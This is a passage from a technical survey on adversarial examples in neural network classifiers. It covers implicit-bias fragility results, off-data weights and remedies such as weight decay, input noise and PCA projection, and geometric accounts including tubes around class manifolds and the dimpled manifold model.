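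With 784 inputs, the size condition allows at most 261 examples, even if they are exactly orthogonal. The experiments used larger datasets, with up to d^1.5 random points on a sphere and random labels, for d from 100 to 1000. At least 92% of the examples had outputs within 10% of the smallest, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped all of these. Varying the width from 100 to 8000 neurons made almost no difference.

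### Data in clusters

No network can generalise from random labels, so those experiments cannot show whether a network that generalises well has the same weakness. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that it can. Their data form k clusters, each with one label. The cluster means have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. Each example is its cluster mean plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every direction.

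If the number of training examples is at least k ln²d and below a very large upper limit, every KKT network classifies new examples correctly with high probability. But a perturbation along the signed sum of the cluster means flips the classification of almost all of them, and its length is at most on the order of √(d/(c²k)). Here c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. Flipping the classifications of a network with one neuron per cluster would require a perturbation longer than √d/8.

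Frei and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of cluster directions each network responds to near an example. The robust network responds only to the direction of that example's cluster, while the KKT network responds to all k directions, as a linear classifier would, so an attacker can add up k small effects. The weakness therefore grows with the number of clusters, and for a fixed small k the theorem does not guarantee that a perturbation much shorter than √d exists.

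Every direction in this model has nonzero variance. With σ = 1, the noise vector has the same length as the cluster means, and the network is still fragile. Adversarial examples therefore do not require unused input directions, even in theory.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) studies similar data with exactly orthogonal cluster centres and finds that this fragility appears soon after training starts, not only in the limit. The weight vectors of hidden neurons become averages of several centres, so the neurons do not learn to recognise single clusters. This makes the network accurate but easy to fool.

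### A random shift for each cluster

Haldar and colleagues adapted Frei and colleagues' proof to obtain a weakness that lies outside the main signal and survives convergence. Let s be the dimension of the signal, d the ambient dimension, and g = d − s the dimension gap. An example from cluster r is

x = M(μᵣ + ξ) + ζᵣ + ω.

The cluster mean μᵣ and the deviation ξ are vectors in s dimensions. The matrix M places them in the d-dimensional input space without changing lengths or angles. The shift ζᵣ is a random vector, drawn once per cluster, with standard deviation τ in each of the d coordinates. The last term, ω, is noise that differs between examples.

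The columns of M span the signal subspace. Haldar and colleagues split each neuron's weight vector into its part in this subspace, the "authentic weights", and the remaining part, the "volatile biases". By the KKT formula, the remaining part equals

Σ λᵢ yᵢ vⱼ aᵢⱼ Q(ζᵣ₍ᵢ₎ + ωᵢ),

where Q removes the component in the signal subspace and r(i) is the cluster of example i. The signal has dropped out. Multiplied by an input from cluster r, the volatile biases give nearly the same number for every member of the cluster, so on ordinary data they act like a bias term. An attacker who moves the input orthogonally to the signal subspace can change that number.

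The theorems make these assumptions:

- Each cluster mean has length √s.
- The means are nearly orthogonal. More exactly, k(p + Δ + 1) is less than a tenth of s − Δ + 1, where p is the largest absolute inner product between two means and Δ is of order √s ln s or dτ², whichever is larger. This limits τ² to the order of s/d.
- The deviation ξ is no longer than √2 ln s, and the noise ω no longer than 1.
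- The shifts are long enough to outweigh the noise and the chance overlaps between them.

Under these assumptions, a converged network classifies any example of this form correctly with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−d/16) (Theorem 4.1). With high probability, perturbations of the following sizes change its classification (Theorem 4.2). Each entry is an upper bound up to a constant factor.

| Direction of the perturbation | L2 norm | L∞ norm |
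|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal to the signal subspace | s / (c√(kgτ²)) | s√(2 log 2g) / (cgτ) |
| Along the signal subspace | √(s / (c²k(2 + τ²))) | (√s + τ√(2 log 2s)) / (c(2 + τ²)) |

For a fixed τ, the L2 bound in the first row falls as 1/√g. But the assumptions force τ to shrink as the ambient dimension grows. With τ² = s/d, the bound becomes

(1/c) √(s/k) √(d/g),

which contains the same ratio of ambient to unused dimensions as Melamed and colleagues' bound. For a signal of 100 dimensions, √(d/g) is 1.41 at an ambient dimension of 200 and 1.03 at 2000. Once the gap is several times the signal dimension, widening it further hardly lowers the L2 bound, which levels off at the same order as the bound along the signal.

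The L∞ bound keeps falling, roughly as √(log g / g), and tends to zero. This is mostly because the L∞ norm measures the largest change to any one coordinate, and a perturbation of fixed length changes each coordinate less when it is spread over more of them. The L∞ strength of attacks along the signal also went to zero when Haldar and colleagues generated M at random in their simulations, which spreads the signal over all the coordinates.

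### These are not off-data directions

The perturbation orthogonal to the signal is a multiple of the signed sum of the cluster shifts, Σ y_q Qζ_q, so the training data vary along it. Without the noise ω, the inputs would lie in a subspace of at most s + k dimensions, and by the KKT formula the weights would be zero in every direction orthogonal to it. The theorem therefore concerns directions of low but nonzero variance and is consistent with the result that off-data weights vanish.

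The variance need not be low in every such direction. Each coordinate of a shift is small, but the whole shift has length about τ√d. When τ² = s/d, this is √s, the same length as the cluster mean. The shift then identifies the cluster, and so the label, about as reliably as the signal does. An attack along the shift can move the input closer to clusters of the other class, so the resulting change in the predicted label is not always an error.

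The guarantee also weakens as the shifts get smaller. Halving τ doubles the L2 bound, because the network puts weight on the shifts in proportion to their size. At τ = 0, there is no guarantee.

With the constants in the proof, the theorem's near-orthogonality condition also requires the signal to have more than two million dimensions. The experiments use far fewer dimensions, so they test the idea separately from the theorem.

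### Simulated data and images

The main simulation used 1000 examples with a 100-dimensional signal. The cluster means had a length of about 10, and the cluster shifts had a length of about 1 in one version and about 10 in the other. Haldar and colleagues trained both layers of a ReLU network with 2000 hidden neurons for 1000 epochs of gradient descent, and repeated this ten times for each ambient dimension. They then increased the strength of a 20-step gradient attack until accuracy fell from 100% to 10%.

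As the ambient dimension grew, attacks orthogonal to the signal needed less L2 strength, in line with the theorem. A shrinking share of the perturbation from an unrestricted attack also lay in the signal subspace. With the ambient dimension fixed at 2000, networks became more robust as the signal dimension increased.

Two repeats of the simulation tested whether leftover initial weights caused the weakness, one with initial weights 100 times smaller and one with weight decay. Both changes made the networks slightly more robust, but the weakness orthogonal to the signal stayed similar. This is the best evidence that the shifts matter on their own, since leftover weights 100 times smaller should have had far less effect.

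The image experiments do not isolate the shifts. Haldar and colleagues added a grey border to each MNIST image; a three-pixel border raises the ambient dimension from 784 to 1156. They trained convolutional networks with Adam for ten epochs, 30 times per setting. Wider borders made the networks easier to fool, though the effect levelled off for L2 attacks. FashionMNIST showed the same trend under L∞ attacks.

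But a constant border does not differ between clusters. In a fully connected network at a KKT point, the only border direction with any weight would be uniform brightening or darkening. The added vulnerability more likely comes from leftover initial weights, or from filters the network learned on the digits and also applies to the border.

In the last experiment, ResNet-18 image classifiers learned to tell dogs from churches with 99% accuracy in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The ambient dimension rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 20.9 to 22.8. Networks at higher resolution were less robust to L∞ attacks of up to 16/255 per pixel. However, the same L∞ limit allows a perturbation five times as long in L2 norm at 320 pixels as at 64, so many other explanations also predict this trend.

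### When convergence does give robustness

Fragility at convergence depends on the activation function as well as the data. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, analysed the function that a ReLU network approximately learns from clustered data when its initial weights are small. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the averaged centres of the positive and negative clusters, this function is proportional to

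σ(x·μ₊) − σ(x·μ₋).

With k orthogonal centres of length 1, a perturbation of order 1/√k is enough to fool it.

In the follow-up, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) change the activation function to a polynomial ReLU, which raises the ReLU's output to a power. They proved that, with this change, gradient flow on Gaussian clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1 finds a classifier with the greatest L2 robustness possible on these data, without training on adversarial examples.

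A simple network with one neuron per cluster shows how raising each neuron's output to a power can help. Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 of them with the opposite label, and the input is at the centre of its own cluster, where the output is 1. The attacker moves the input by a small amount a towards each of the 50 opposing centres. With an ordinary ReLU and no biases, this lowers the output by 50a, so the input reaches the boundary at a = 0.02, with a perturbation of length 0.14. If each neuron squares its output, the small responses of the opposing neurons become much smaller, and the same move lowers the output by only 50a². This attack then needs a = 0.14 and a perturbation of length 1. The best attack on the squared network still needs a length of 0.71, half the distance between two centres.

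The 2025 guarantee is for gradient flow, which has no step count. As Smorodinsky and colleagues point out, it therefore does not show whether gradient descent can find such a classifier in a practical number of steps.

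## Reducing off-data sensitivity: initial scale, weight decay, noise and projection

Training rarely runs long enough to make off-data weights negligible, but other methods can reduce them faster. The weights can start smaller, weight decay can shrink them at every step, and noise that moves training inputs outside the data subspace P can give them gradients. Projecting inputs onto P before the classifier prevents these weights from affecting the output.

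### Smaller initial weights

The two-layer ReLU network of Melamed and colleagues normally starts with weights of variance 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. For a general initial scale β, their Theorem 6.1 bounds the off-data gradient at any input x₀ in P from above:

‖Π∇N(x₀)‖ ≤ β√(2kℓ/m),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). As before, m is the number of hidden neurons, k the number active at x₀, and ℓ the number of off-data directions. The proof mirrors that of the lower bound in Theorem 4.1, which also scales with β and is only a factor of 2 below this one. Dividing the initial weights by ten therefore divides the off-data gradient by ten.

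With β = 1/(d√2), the bound on the gradient is at most 1/√d, because k cannot exceed m and ℓ cannot exceed d. Cancelling an output of constant size then takes a perturbation of order √d, about as long as the input. For 784 inputs, this initial scale is about 40 times smaller than the standard one. The gradient is then at most 0.036, so cancelling an output of 3 takes a perturbation of length at least 84, three times the norm of a typical input.

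Even if the slope at x₀ is small, a short perturbation could still change the output a lot by switching on other neurons that make the slope steeper. A cruder bound holds whichever neurons are active. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so an off-data move z changes the network's output by at most (1/√m) Σ |Πwᵢ·z|. For Gaussian off-data weights, this is at most about β(√m + √ℓ)‖z‖. With 100 hidden neurons and 752 off-data directions, bringing an output of 3 to zero therefore takes an off-data move of length at least about 89 at the small scale, compared with 2.2 at the standard scale.

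Small initial weights can slow training. He et al. see the long delays near the origin in deep linear networks as a theoretical reason for the common advice against starting there. If training also changes the output layer, growing output weights can amplify the effect of the remaining off-data weights and undo part of the reduction in sensitivity.

### Weight decay

An L2 penalty adds ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, and its gradient is λw. The rest of the loss has no gradient in off-data directions, so a step of size η gives

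Πw(t + 1) = Πw(t) − ηλΠw(t) = (1 − ηλ)Πw(t).

After T steps, the off-data weights are (1 − ηλ)^T times their starting values. The bound on the off-data gradient in Theorem 6.2 of Melamed et al. shrinks by the same factor. He et al. state that the penalty also makes the off-data weights in the first layer of deeper ReLU networks decay to zero.

With ηλ = 10⁻⁴ and 50,000 steps, the factor is about e⁻⁵, so the off-data weights shrink about 150-fold. In the earlier linear example, this increases the off-data distance from 3.2 to about 470 if the output is unchanged. In practice the penalty also reduces the output, because it acts on the weights inside P too. Those weights settle at a nonzero size because the gradient of the data loss counteracts the penalty, but the off-data weights receive no such gradient and keep shrinking.

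How much weight decay shrinks a weight that receives no other gradient depends only on ηλT, the product of step size, weight decay and number of steps, which can be tiny at ordinary settings. Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST for about 10,000 steps with a step size of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, which multiplies the effective step size by about ten. At these settings, a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ would shrink such a weight by only half a percent, while 10⁻¹ would shrink it about 150-fold.

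### Boundaries and attacks in trained networks

Melamed and colleagues tested both remedies on low-dimensional data. Their simplest data set has seven points on the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). They trained both layers of a ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons until the smallest correct output reached 0.3. With default settings, the decision boundary passed close to the points in the off-data direction. It was much farther away when they divided the initial weights by 3 or used an L2 penalty of 0.005. A five-layer network showed the same pattern.

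The other set has 25 points on a flat grid in three dimensions. With default initial weights and 400 hidden neurons, either remedy turned the boundary almost perpendicular to the grid, so moving a point vertically hardly brought it closer to the boundary. A milder version used 4000 hidden neurons and a grid at height 0.5. That plane does not pass through the origin, so the weights along the vertical axis receive gradients, much as a bias would, and the theorems do not strictly apply.

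These plots cover only one or two data dimensions, but Melamed and colleagues also attacked three-layer networks with 784 inputs. One data set was random points on a sphere within a 28-dimensional subspace, and the other was MNIST images projected onto their first 32 principal components. They divided the first layer's initial weights by increasing factors, trained the network, and measured how far a gradient attack had to move each of 200 random points to change its label.

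| Allowed perturbation | Effect of smaller initial weights |
|---|---|
| Off-data only | Longer distance to the boundary |
| Within the data subspace only | Almost no change |
| Any direction | Longer distance to the boundary |

The linear formulas predict this. Shrinking the off-data weights does not change the distance within P, which is an upper bound on the unrestricted distance. The MNIST result applies to the projected images, in which every discarded component has zero variance. In the original images, most of those components vary a little, so their weights do not stay at their starting values.

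### Weight decay as a change of scale

Strong weight decay made LeNet harder to fool, even though its first layer is convolutional and may have no frozen weights. Tanay and Griffin's explanation for this concerns directions in which the data do vary.

The output of a linear classifier is ‖w‖d(x), where d(x) is the signed distance from x to the boundary. The loss on an example with label y is therefore f(‖w‖ · y d(x)), so ‖w‖ scales the distances that enter the loss. The strongly regularised support vector machines tilted less because, with a small ‖w‖, every example contributes to the loss, not only the misclassified ones. Logistic loss behaves the same way, since it is close to log 2 − ½‖w‖ y d(x) when ‖w‖ is small and to ‖w‖ max(−y d(x), 0) when ‖w‖ is large.

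In a network, the length of the output's gradient at x replaces ‖w‖, and d(x) becomes a linear estimate of the distance. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) adds that in an l-layer ReLU network without biases or normalisation layers, multiplying all weights by c multiplies the class scores by c^l. Smaller scores mean less confident predictions, so correctly classified examples keep contributing to the loss.

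On MNIST, LeNet's test error was 1.2% with a weight decay of 10⁻¹ and 1.6% with 10⁻⁴. Tanay and Griffin then attacked both networks on one image of each digit. Fooling the network with stronger weight decay took larger perturbations, which also looked more meaningful to people. However, the test used only ten images and a simple attack.

Tanay and Griffin found that weight decay helps less as models become more nonlinear. In a linear classifier, a single number sets the scale for all examples, and a single angle determines the average distance. A deep network has a different gradient at every input, and weight decay controls these gradients only indirectly, through the weights they share. The estimate d(x) is also accurate only where the network is nearly linear. Batch normalisation further weakens the effect of weight decay, because the layer's output doesn't change when the weights before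 it are rescaled. Tanay and Griffin leave open whether better tuning could make weight decay more effective in nonlinear models.

Weight decay gave only a small gain on CIFAR-10, even for a shallow network. Galloway and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network with and without weight decay and attacked it with up to 20 gradient steps. For perturbations below 16/255 per pixel, weight decay usually raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. For larger perturbations, the network without weight decay was more accurate, although its accuracy had fallen to about 15%.

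### Input noise as a penalty

Noise gives the training inputs some variance in every direction, so the off-data weights start to affect the loss. Suppose that training adds fresh noise ξ to an input each time it appears, with mean zero and variance s² in every coordinate. In linear regression, the expected squared error on one example is

E[(w·(x + ξ) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y)E[w·ξ] + E[(w·ξ)²]
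= (w·x − y)² + s²‖w‖².

The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. Since ‖w‖² = ‖w_P‖² + ‖Πw‖², the noise adds a penalty of s²‖Πw‖² on weights that training on clean data doesn't change. If the loss is half the squared error, the noise is equivalent to an L2 penalty with λ = s². With s = 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, 50,000 steps again shrink the off-data weights about 150-fold on average. For 784-dimensional inputs, this noise has a length of about 2.8, a tenth of the length of a typical input.

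The calculation is exact for linear regression at any noise level. For nonlinear models, *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that small noise acts as a penalty on the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. A Taylor expansion also produces a second-derivative term, but to leading order this term is zero at the minimum.

The penalty is weaker for a confident classifier. With logistic loss, Bishop's formula gives a penalty proportional to p(1 − p) times the squared gradient of the output f, where p is the predicted probability. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at an output of 0 (an undecided classifier), 0.045 at 3 and 0.00005 at 10. Small noise therefore has little effect on the off-data weights once the outputs are large, whereas weight decay shrinks these weights at the same rate however large the outputs are.

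Using the same noisy copy of each example throughout training is less effective. The noise then correlates with the labels by chance, which can leave large weights along the noise directions if there are too few examples. In He and colleagues' experiments, ReLU networks needed many more examples than linear ones to keep off-data sensitivity low. They also warn that noise can reduce accuracy on ordinary data. If the data lie on a curved surface, noise in all directions can move examples with different labels to the same place.

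### Adversarial training in linear models

Adversarial training replaces random noise with the worst perturbation of a given size. For an L2 limit ε, it moves a linear classifier's training input from x to x − εyw/‖w‖. The loss becomes f(‖w‖(y d(x) − ε)). Galloway and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as translating the data relative to the loss, and weight decay as scaling the loss.

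The perturbed input leaves P whenever w has an off-data part, and this gives the off-data weights a gradient. If g is the average size of the loss's slope, one step multiplies Πw by

1 − ηεg/‖w‖.

The off-data weights shrink, but with logistic loss, g falls towards zero as the outputs on the perturbed examples grow. The shrinkage then slows, as it does with noise.

With squared error, the pressure on the off-data weights does not fade. The worst perturbation adds ε‖w‖ to the absolute error on every example, so a classifier that fits all the labels exactly has a loss of ε²‖w‖². The exact fit with the smallest norm therefore has the lowest loss of all exact fits, and it has no off-data weights. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proves that, with fewer examples than inputs, this minimum-norm fit also has a lower loss than any inexact fit when ε is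 below a threshold. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) had already reported the threshold and given lower bounds on it. In the later paper's experiments, the threshold rises with the ratio of inputs to examples.

Removing all off-data weights is best against L2 attacks but not always against L∞ ones. Training against L∞ perturbations finds the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm, which can have off-data weights. Suppose that the only training input is (2, 1), with label 2. The fit without off-data weights is (0.8, 0.4), while the fit with the smallest L1 norm is (1, 0). To bring the output to zero, an L∞ attacker needs to change each coordinate by up to 1.67 for the first fit and 2 for the second. An L2 attacker needs a perturbation of length 2.24 for the first fit and 2 for the second.

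Galloway and colleagues compared the methods on a task from Goodfellow and colleagues, in which logistic regression separates MNIST 3s from 7s. The attack changes each pixel by up to 0.25.

| Training | Ordinary test error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 penalty of 0.05, starting from the difference between class means | 4% | 59% |
| L2 penalty of 3.25, random start | about 4% | 64% |
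| L1 penalty of 3.25, random start | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training | about 4% | 29% |

Adversarial training worked best against the attack used in training. But changing only a few pixels, at the positions of the largest and smallest weights, reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to chance. The undefended model resisted this second attack, and the model with the L2 penalty of 0.05 was reasonably robust to both.

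The perturbation that fooled the undefended model had a noisy border three to five pixels wide, where the weights were small but nonzero. An L∞ attacker can use even tiny weights if there are enough of them. Galloway and colleagues suggest cropping the images or removing the connections to these pixels, which would delete those weights.

### Projection before classification

A projection can delete weights along any direction, not only those of single pixels. Let Q keep the first K principal components of an input and set the rest to zero. A linear classifier applied to Qx computes

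w·Qx + b = (Qw)·x + b,

so its effective weights are Qw. If the kept components span P, Q leaves every training input unchanged and removes every off-data perturbation. This works for any classifier behind the projection, including a deep network, because Q(x + δ) = Qx for every δ in P⊥.

An attacker can still perturb the kept components, where a linear classifier's distance to the decision boundary is |f(x)|/‖Qw‖. In the earlier example with an output of 3, projection increases the full distance from 2.2 to 3.2 if w_P is as long as the off-data weights, but by only 5% if w_P has length 3. A fair test therefore needs an attacker who knows about the projection and perturbs only the kept components.

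*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) proposed PCA as a defence and tested it against white-box attacks, in which the attacker fully knows the classifier. On sensor recordings of human activities, keeping 70 components reduced the attack's success rate against a linear support vector machine from 77.3% to 48.3% at a perturbation size of 0.5. The perturbation size needed to cause 90% errors rose from 0.65 to 0.93. On MNIST, keeping 70 components raised accuracy on unperturbed images from 97.47% to 97.52%, but keeping far fewer reduced it steeply. A support vector machine already puts no weight on directions of zero variance, so the added robustness must come from discarding low-variance directions.

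Carlini and Wagner attacked this defence with perfect knowledge of it, using 26 models they had trained. Projection made a small fully connected network more robust, but the network was still easier to fool than an undefended convolutional network. Projecting images onto the first components and back to pixels before giving them to a convolutional network did not help. They concluded that the defence is not secure against white-box attacks.

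Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compared ordinary PCA with sparse PCA, which builds each component from only a few pixels (here about 5%). They kept 100 to 200 components and trained a small ReLU network on the projected data. Their white-box attacks used gradients of the whole model, including the projection, and took up to 40 steps.

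Sparse PCA was more robust than ordinary PCA under every L∞ attack. On MNIST, a one-step attack of 0.1 per pixel left accuracy above 95% with sparse PCA and below 80% with ordinary PCA. At 0.2 per pixel, accuracy was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to guessing with ordinary PCA. Sparse PCA also did better at telling aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Its advantage was smaller on MNIST under L2 attacks, and slight under an attack that only queries the model's outputs. The study compared only the two projections, so it does not show how much either improves on a network without projection.

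For a linear classifier with weights u on the projected features Wx, Steunou and colleagues give the exact safe distance as the output divided by ‖Wᵀu‖₁ for L∞ attacks and by ‖Wᵀu‖₂ for L2 attacks. These are the usual distance formulas with effective weights Wᵀu. They explain the L∞ result well, because a component of length 1 can have an L1 norm of up to 28 if it is spread over 784 pixels, but at most 6.3 if it uses only 39.

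Steunou and colleagues' bound does not support their claim that sparsity also improves the L2 guarantee. The bound depends on the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. That factor is exactly 1 for ordinary PCA and at least 1 for any other set of unit-length components. Sparse components also need not lie in P, so sparse PCA can let through off-data perturbations that ordinary PCA would remove. For data along (2, 1), for example, the sparse component (1, 0) is partly off-data.

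### When the variance is low but not zero

Along a low-variance direction z, the data determine the weight that training approaches. Suppose that the loss is half the squared error, the label has variance 1, and z has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the label but none with the other directions. With an L2 penalty λ, the best weight is

w_z = ρσ / (σ² + λ).

Fresh input noise of variance s² has the same effect as λ = s². For a weak correlation of ρ = 0.1, the formula gives these weights:

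| Standard deviation σ | No penalty | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | starting value | 0 | 0 |

Any positive penalty eventually removes the off-data weights, but a weak one can leave large weights in directions where the data's standard deviation σ is close to √λ. With λ = 0.0001 and σ = 0.01, a move of 0.2 along z, or 20 standard deviations, cancels an output of 1. A stronger penalty shrinks this weight, but the model then makes less use of any real evidence that z provides. A projection that drops low-variance components discards the same evidence, which was substantial in Prach and Lampert's tests on CIFAR-10.

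Projection onto P itself and a smaller initial scale give lasting protection only along directions in which the training data has exactly zero variance. Projection onto P keeps every direction in which the data varies, even slightly, so the low-variance directions stay open to attack. A smaller initial scale does not change the weight that training approaches along a low-variance direction, but it can still help for a while because training is slow to replace the initial weight there.

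## Curved data manifolds and boundaries that stay close to them

The results on frozen weights require data that lie in a lower-dimensional linear subspace. Images more plausibly lie near a curved surface, or data manifold. At each point x of a k-dimensional manifold M in d-dimensional space, the k-dimensional tangent space contains the directions along the surface, and the (d − k)-dimensional normal space contains the directions perpendicular to it. These spaces are the same at every point of a flat manifold but change from point to point on a curved one.

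The unit circle around the origin has a normal direction that changes from point to point. It is horizontal at (1, 0) and vertical at (0, 1). The circle has codimension 1 but spans the plane, so no direction is orthogonal to all the data and no weight component stays frozen during training. Gradient descent changes each first-layer weight vector by a weighted sum of training inputs, and every input x on this circle is perpendicular to the circle at x, so training acts directly on the normal direction.

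Even when data is curved, some directions can be orthogonal to every example. If a circle lies in the first two coordinates of a 784-dimensional space, the other 782 coordinates are zero in every example, so training doesn't change the weights on them. "Normal to the data" can therefore mean orthogonal to every example, or only perpendicular to the manifold at one point.

### The open problem

Melamed and colleagues state the general case as Open Problem 7.1. Suppose a network is trained on examples sampled from a manifold M, and x₀ is a point in M. Under what conditions on the manifold, the distribution and the network is there a small adversarial perturbation orthogonal to the tangent space at x₀? They describe their theorem as the special case in which all tangent spaces are equal.

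The theorem places no condition on how the data are arranged inside P, so they may form any curved manifold there. Every direction in P⊥ is then normal to that manifold at every point, and so is the universal off-data perturbation. The hard case is a manifold that spans the whole input space, such as the spiral that winds through all ten dimensions.

Haldar and colleagues' model of randomly shifted clusters comes closest to a solution. Apart from noise, each cluster lies on its own flat piece, and the pieces do not share one low-dimensional subspace. But a single matrix maps all the pieces into the input space, so they are parallel and the tangent space is the same everywhere. No general solution seems to have appeared by late 2026.

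### Tubes around class manifolds

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, first consider what a robust classifier must achieve on curved data, regardless of how it is trained. Each class has its own manifold. The ε-tube around a manifold is the set of points within distance ε of it, and a classifier withstands all perturbations up to size ε if it labels every tube correctly. The tube has the full dimension d of the input space, even when the manifold is only a curve.

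The ideal boundary in this framework is the decision axis, which consists of the points that are equally close to the data of two classes and no closer to any other class. It stays as far from the data as possible, like the max-margin boundary of a linear classifier, and its shortest distance to the data is the greatest robustness any classifier can have.

This axis depends on the norm. For two concentric spheres with radii r₁ < r₂, the L2 axis is the sphere halfway between them. Under the L∞ norm the "balls" are cubes, whose corners reach much farther than their faces. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell rest a cube on the pole of the inner sphere and let it grow until its corners touch the outer sphere. With d input coordinates, the centre of the cube is then at a height of

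Δ = (√(r₁² + 3r₂² + d(r₂² − r₁²)) − 2r₁) / (d + 3)

above the pole. For radii of 1 and 3 and d = 784, this is 0.098, while the L2 axis is at distance 1. The boundary with the best L∞ robustness is therefore about ten times closer to the inner sphere in L2 distance than it could be, and the gap grows as √d. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to explain why an MNIST network trained against L∞ perturbations kept only 35% accuracy under an L2 attack. Other researchers had attributed that result to overfitting.

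Curvature also makes robustness expensive for ReLU networks, because their boundaries consist of flat pieces. In the plane, a boundary between circles of radius r₁ and r₂ that stays at least ε away from both needs at least

π / arccos((r₁ + ε)/(r₂ − ε))

line segments. For radii of 1 and 3, three segments are enough to separate the circles, but robustness of 0.9 takes at least eight and robustness of 0.99 at least 23. The number grows exponentially with dimension. For spheres of the same radii in 20 dimensions, robustness of 0.9 already takes more than ten million flat pieces.

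### Covering a tube with balls

Adversarial training asks for correct labels in a ball around each training example, which is less than the whole tube. A point at height ε above a flat manifold is within ε of an example only if it is directly above one. In high codimension almost all of the tube's volume lies near its outer surface, so balls of radius ε miss nearly all of it. With codimension c and n training examples, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the balls cover at most a share

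π^(k/2) · [Γ(c/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] · nε^k / vol(M)

of the tube, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and vol(M) is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold. For a square of side 20 with 225 examples and ε = 1, this is 29% at codimension 10, 3.5% at codimension 100 and 0.7% at codimension 500.

The missing volume is mostly in the outer shell of the tube, so the figures make the problem look worse than it is. If every point of a flat manifold is within δ of a training example, balls of radius 1 around the examples cover the whole tube of radius √(1 − δ²), whatever the codimension. With δ = 0.5, that radius is 0.87. High codimension is a problem only when the required robustness is close to the radius of the balls.

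A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, needs fewer examples than training on balls does. For two parallel flat k-dimensional sheets a distance of 2 apart, it is robust up to ε if δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε), while training on balls of radius 1 requires δ ≤ √(1 − ε²). The number of examples grows as δ^(−k), so training on balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many. At ε = 0.5, the ratio is 2.7 for two-dimensional sheets and about 18,000 for 20-dimensional ones.

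This comparison assumes the worst case for the ball method, in which the classifier can do anything outside the balls. Real classifiers are more constrained. For example, a linear classifier that is correct on two balls of one class is also correct on everything between them.

In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replace the ball around each example with its Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to that example than to any other. These cells leave no gaps, and they stretch far along the normal directions when the examples are dense. The experimenter also doesn't have to choose a perturbation size. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report a large improvement over the best earlier results on MNIST and competitive results on CIFAR-10.

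### Experiments with rising codimension

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the role of codimension on two artificial data sets, raising it by adding coordinates that are zero in all the data. CIRCLES consists of two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3 and 1000 random training points on each. PLANES consists of two parallel squares of side 20, 2 apart. The best possible robustness is 1 in both.

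On CIRCLES, ordinarily trained networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension rose, on average over 20 training runs. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled almost all of the same adversarial examples correctly.

On PLANES, they trained networks on adversarial examples at distances of up to 1. Attacks still succeeded at distances below 1, and the distance needed shrank as the codimension rose. Raising the number of training examples from 450 to 1682 and then to 6498 helped, but the networks remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 examples. Gaps between the balls explain only part of this weakness. With 1682 examples, δ is 0.5, so any adversarial example closer than 0.87 lies inside a ball that the network was trained to classify correctly. The training target was also demanding, because balls of radius 1 around points on opposite sheets touch and leave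 no room for the boundary.

They also measured the angle between one-step attacks on CIRCLES and the normal space. The last column gives the share that random directions would reach.

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At codimension 100 and above, the alignment is roughly no stronger than chance would produce. At codimension 1 it exceeds chance, but the only normal direction is the radial one, which leads to the other class, so even a perfect classifier would be vulnerable in that direction.

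Curvature may contribute little to the CIRCLES result. The added coordinates are zero in every example, so without weight decay the first-layer weights on them keep their initial values, even under Adam. These initial weights alone could therefore explain the falling robustness. Repeating the experiment with much smaller initial weights would test this.

The MNIST comparison also overstates the advantage of nearest neighbours, because the attack targeted the network. At an L∞ size of 0.5, perturbations that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0% accuracy left a nearest-neighbour classifier at 78%. An attack that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier succeeded against it but failed against the network. Some of those adversarial digits had begun to look like the other class, so the changed label was arguably correct.

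### The dimpled manifold model

The analyses based on tubes and balls describe what a boundary needs to be robust. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose an account of the boundary that training actually produces.

Their standard picture is a flat, horizontal sheet of images at half height in a cube, with clusters of two classes scattered over it. In their simulation, the boundary was a nearly horizontal surface close to the sheet, rather than the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect. Shallow dimples in this surface pass below the clusters of one class and above those of the other, so every image is a short vertical distance from the other class's region.

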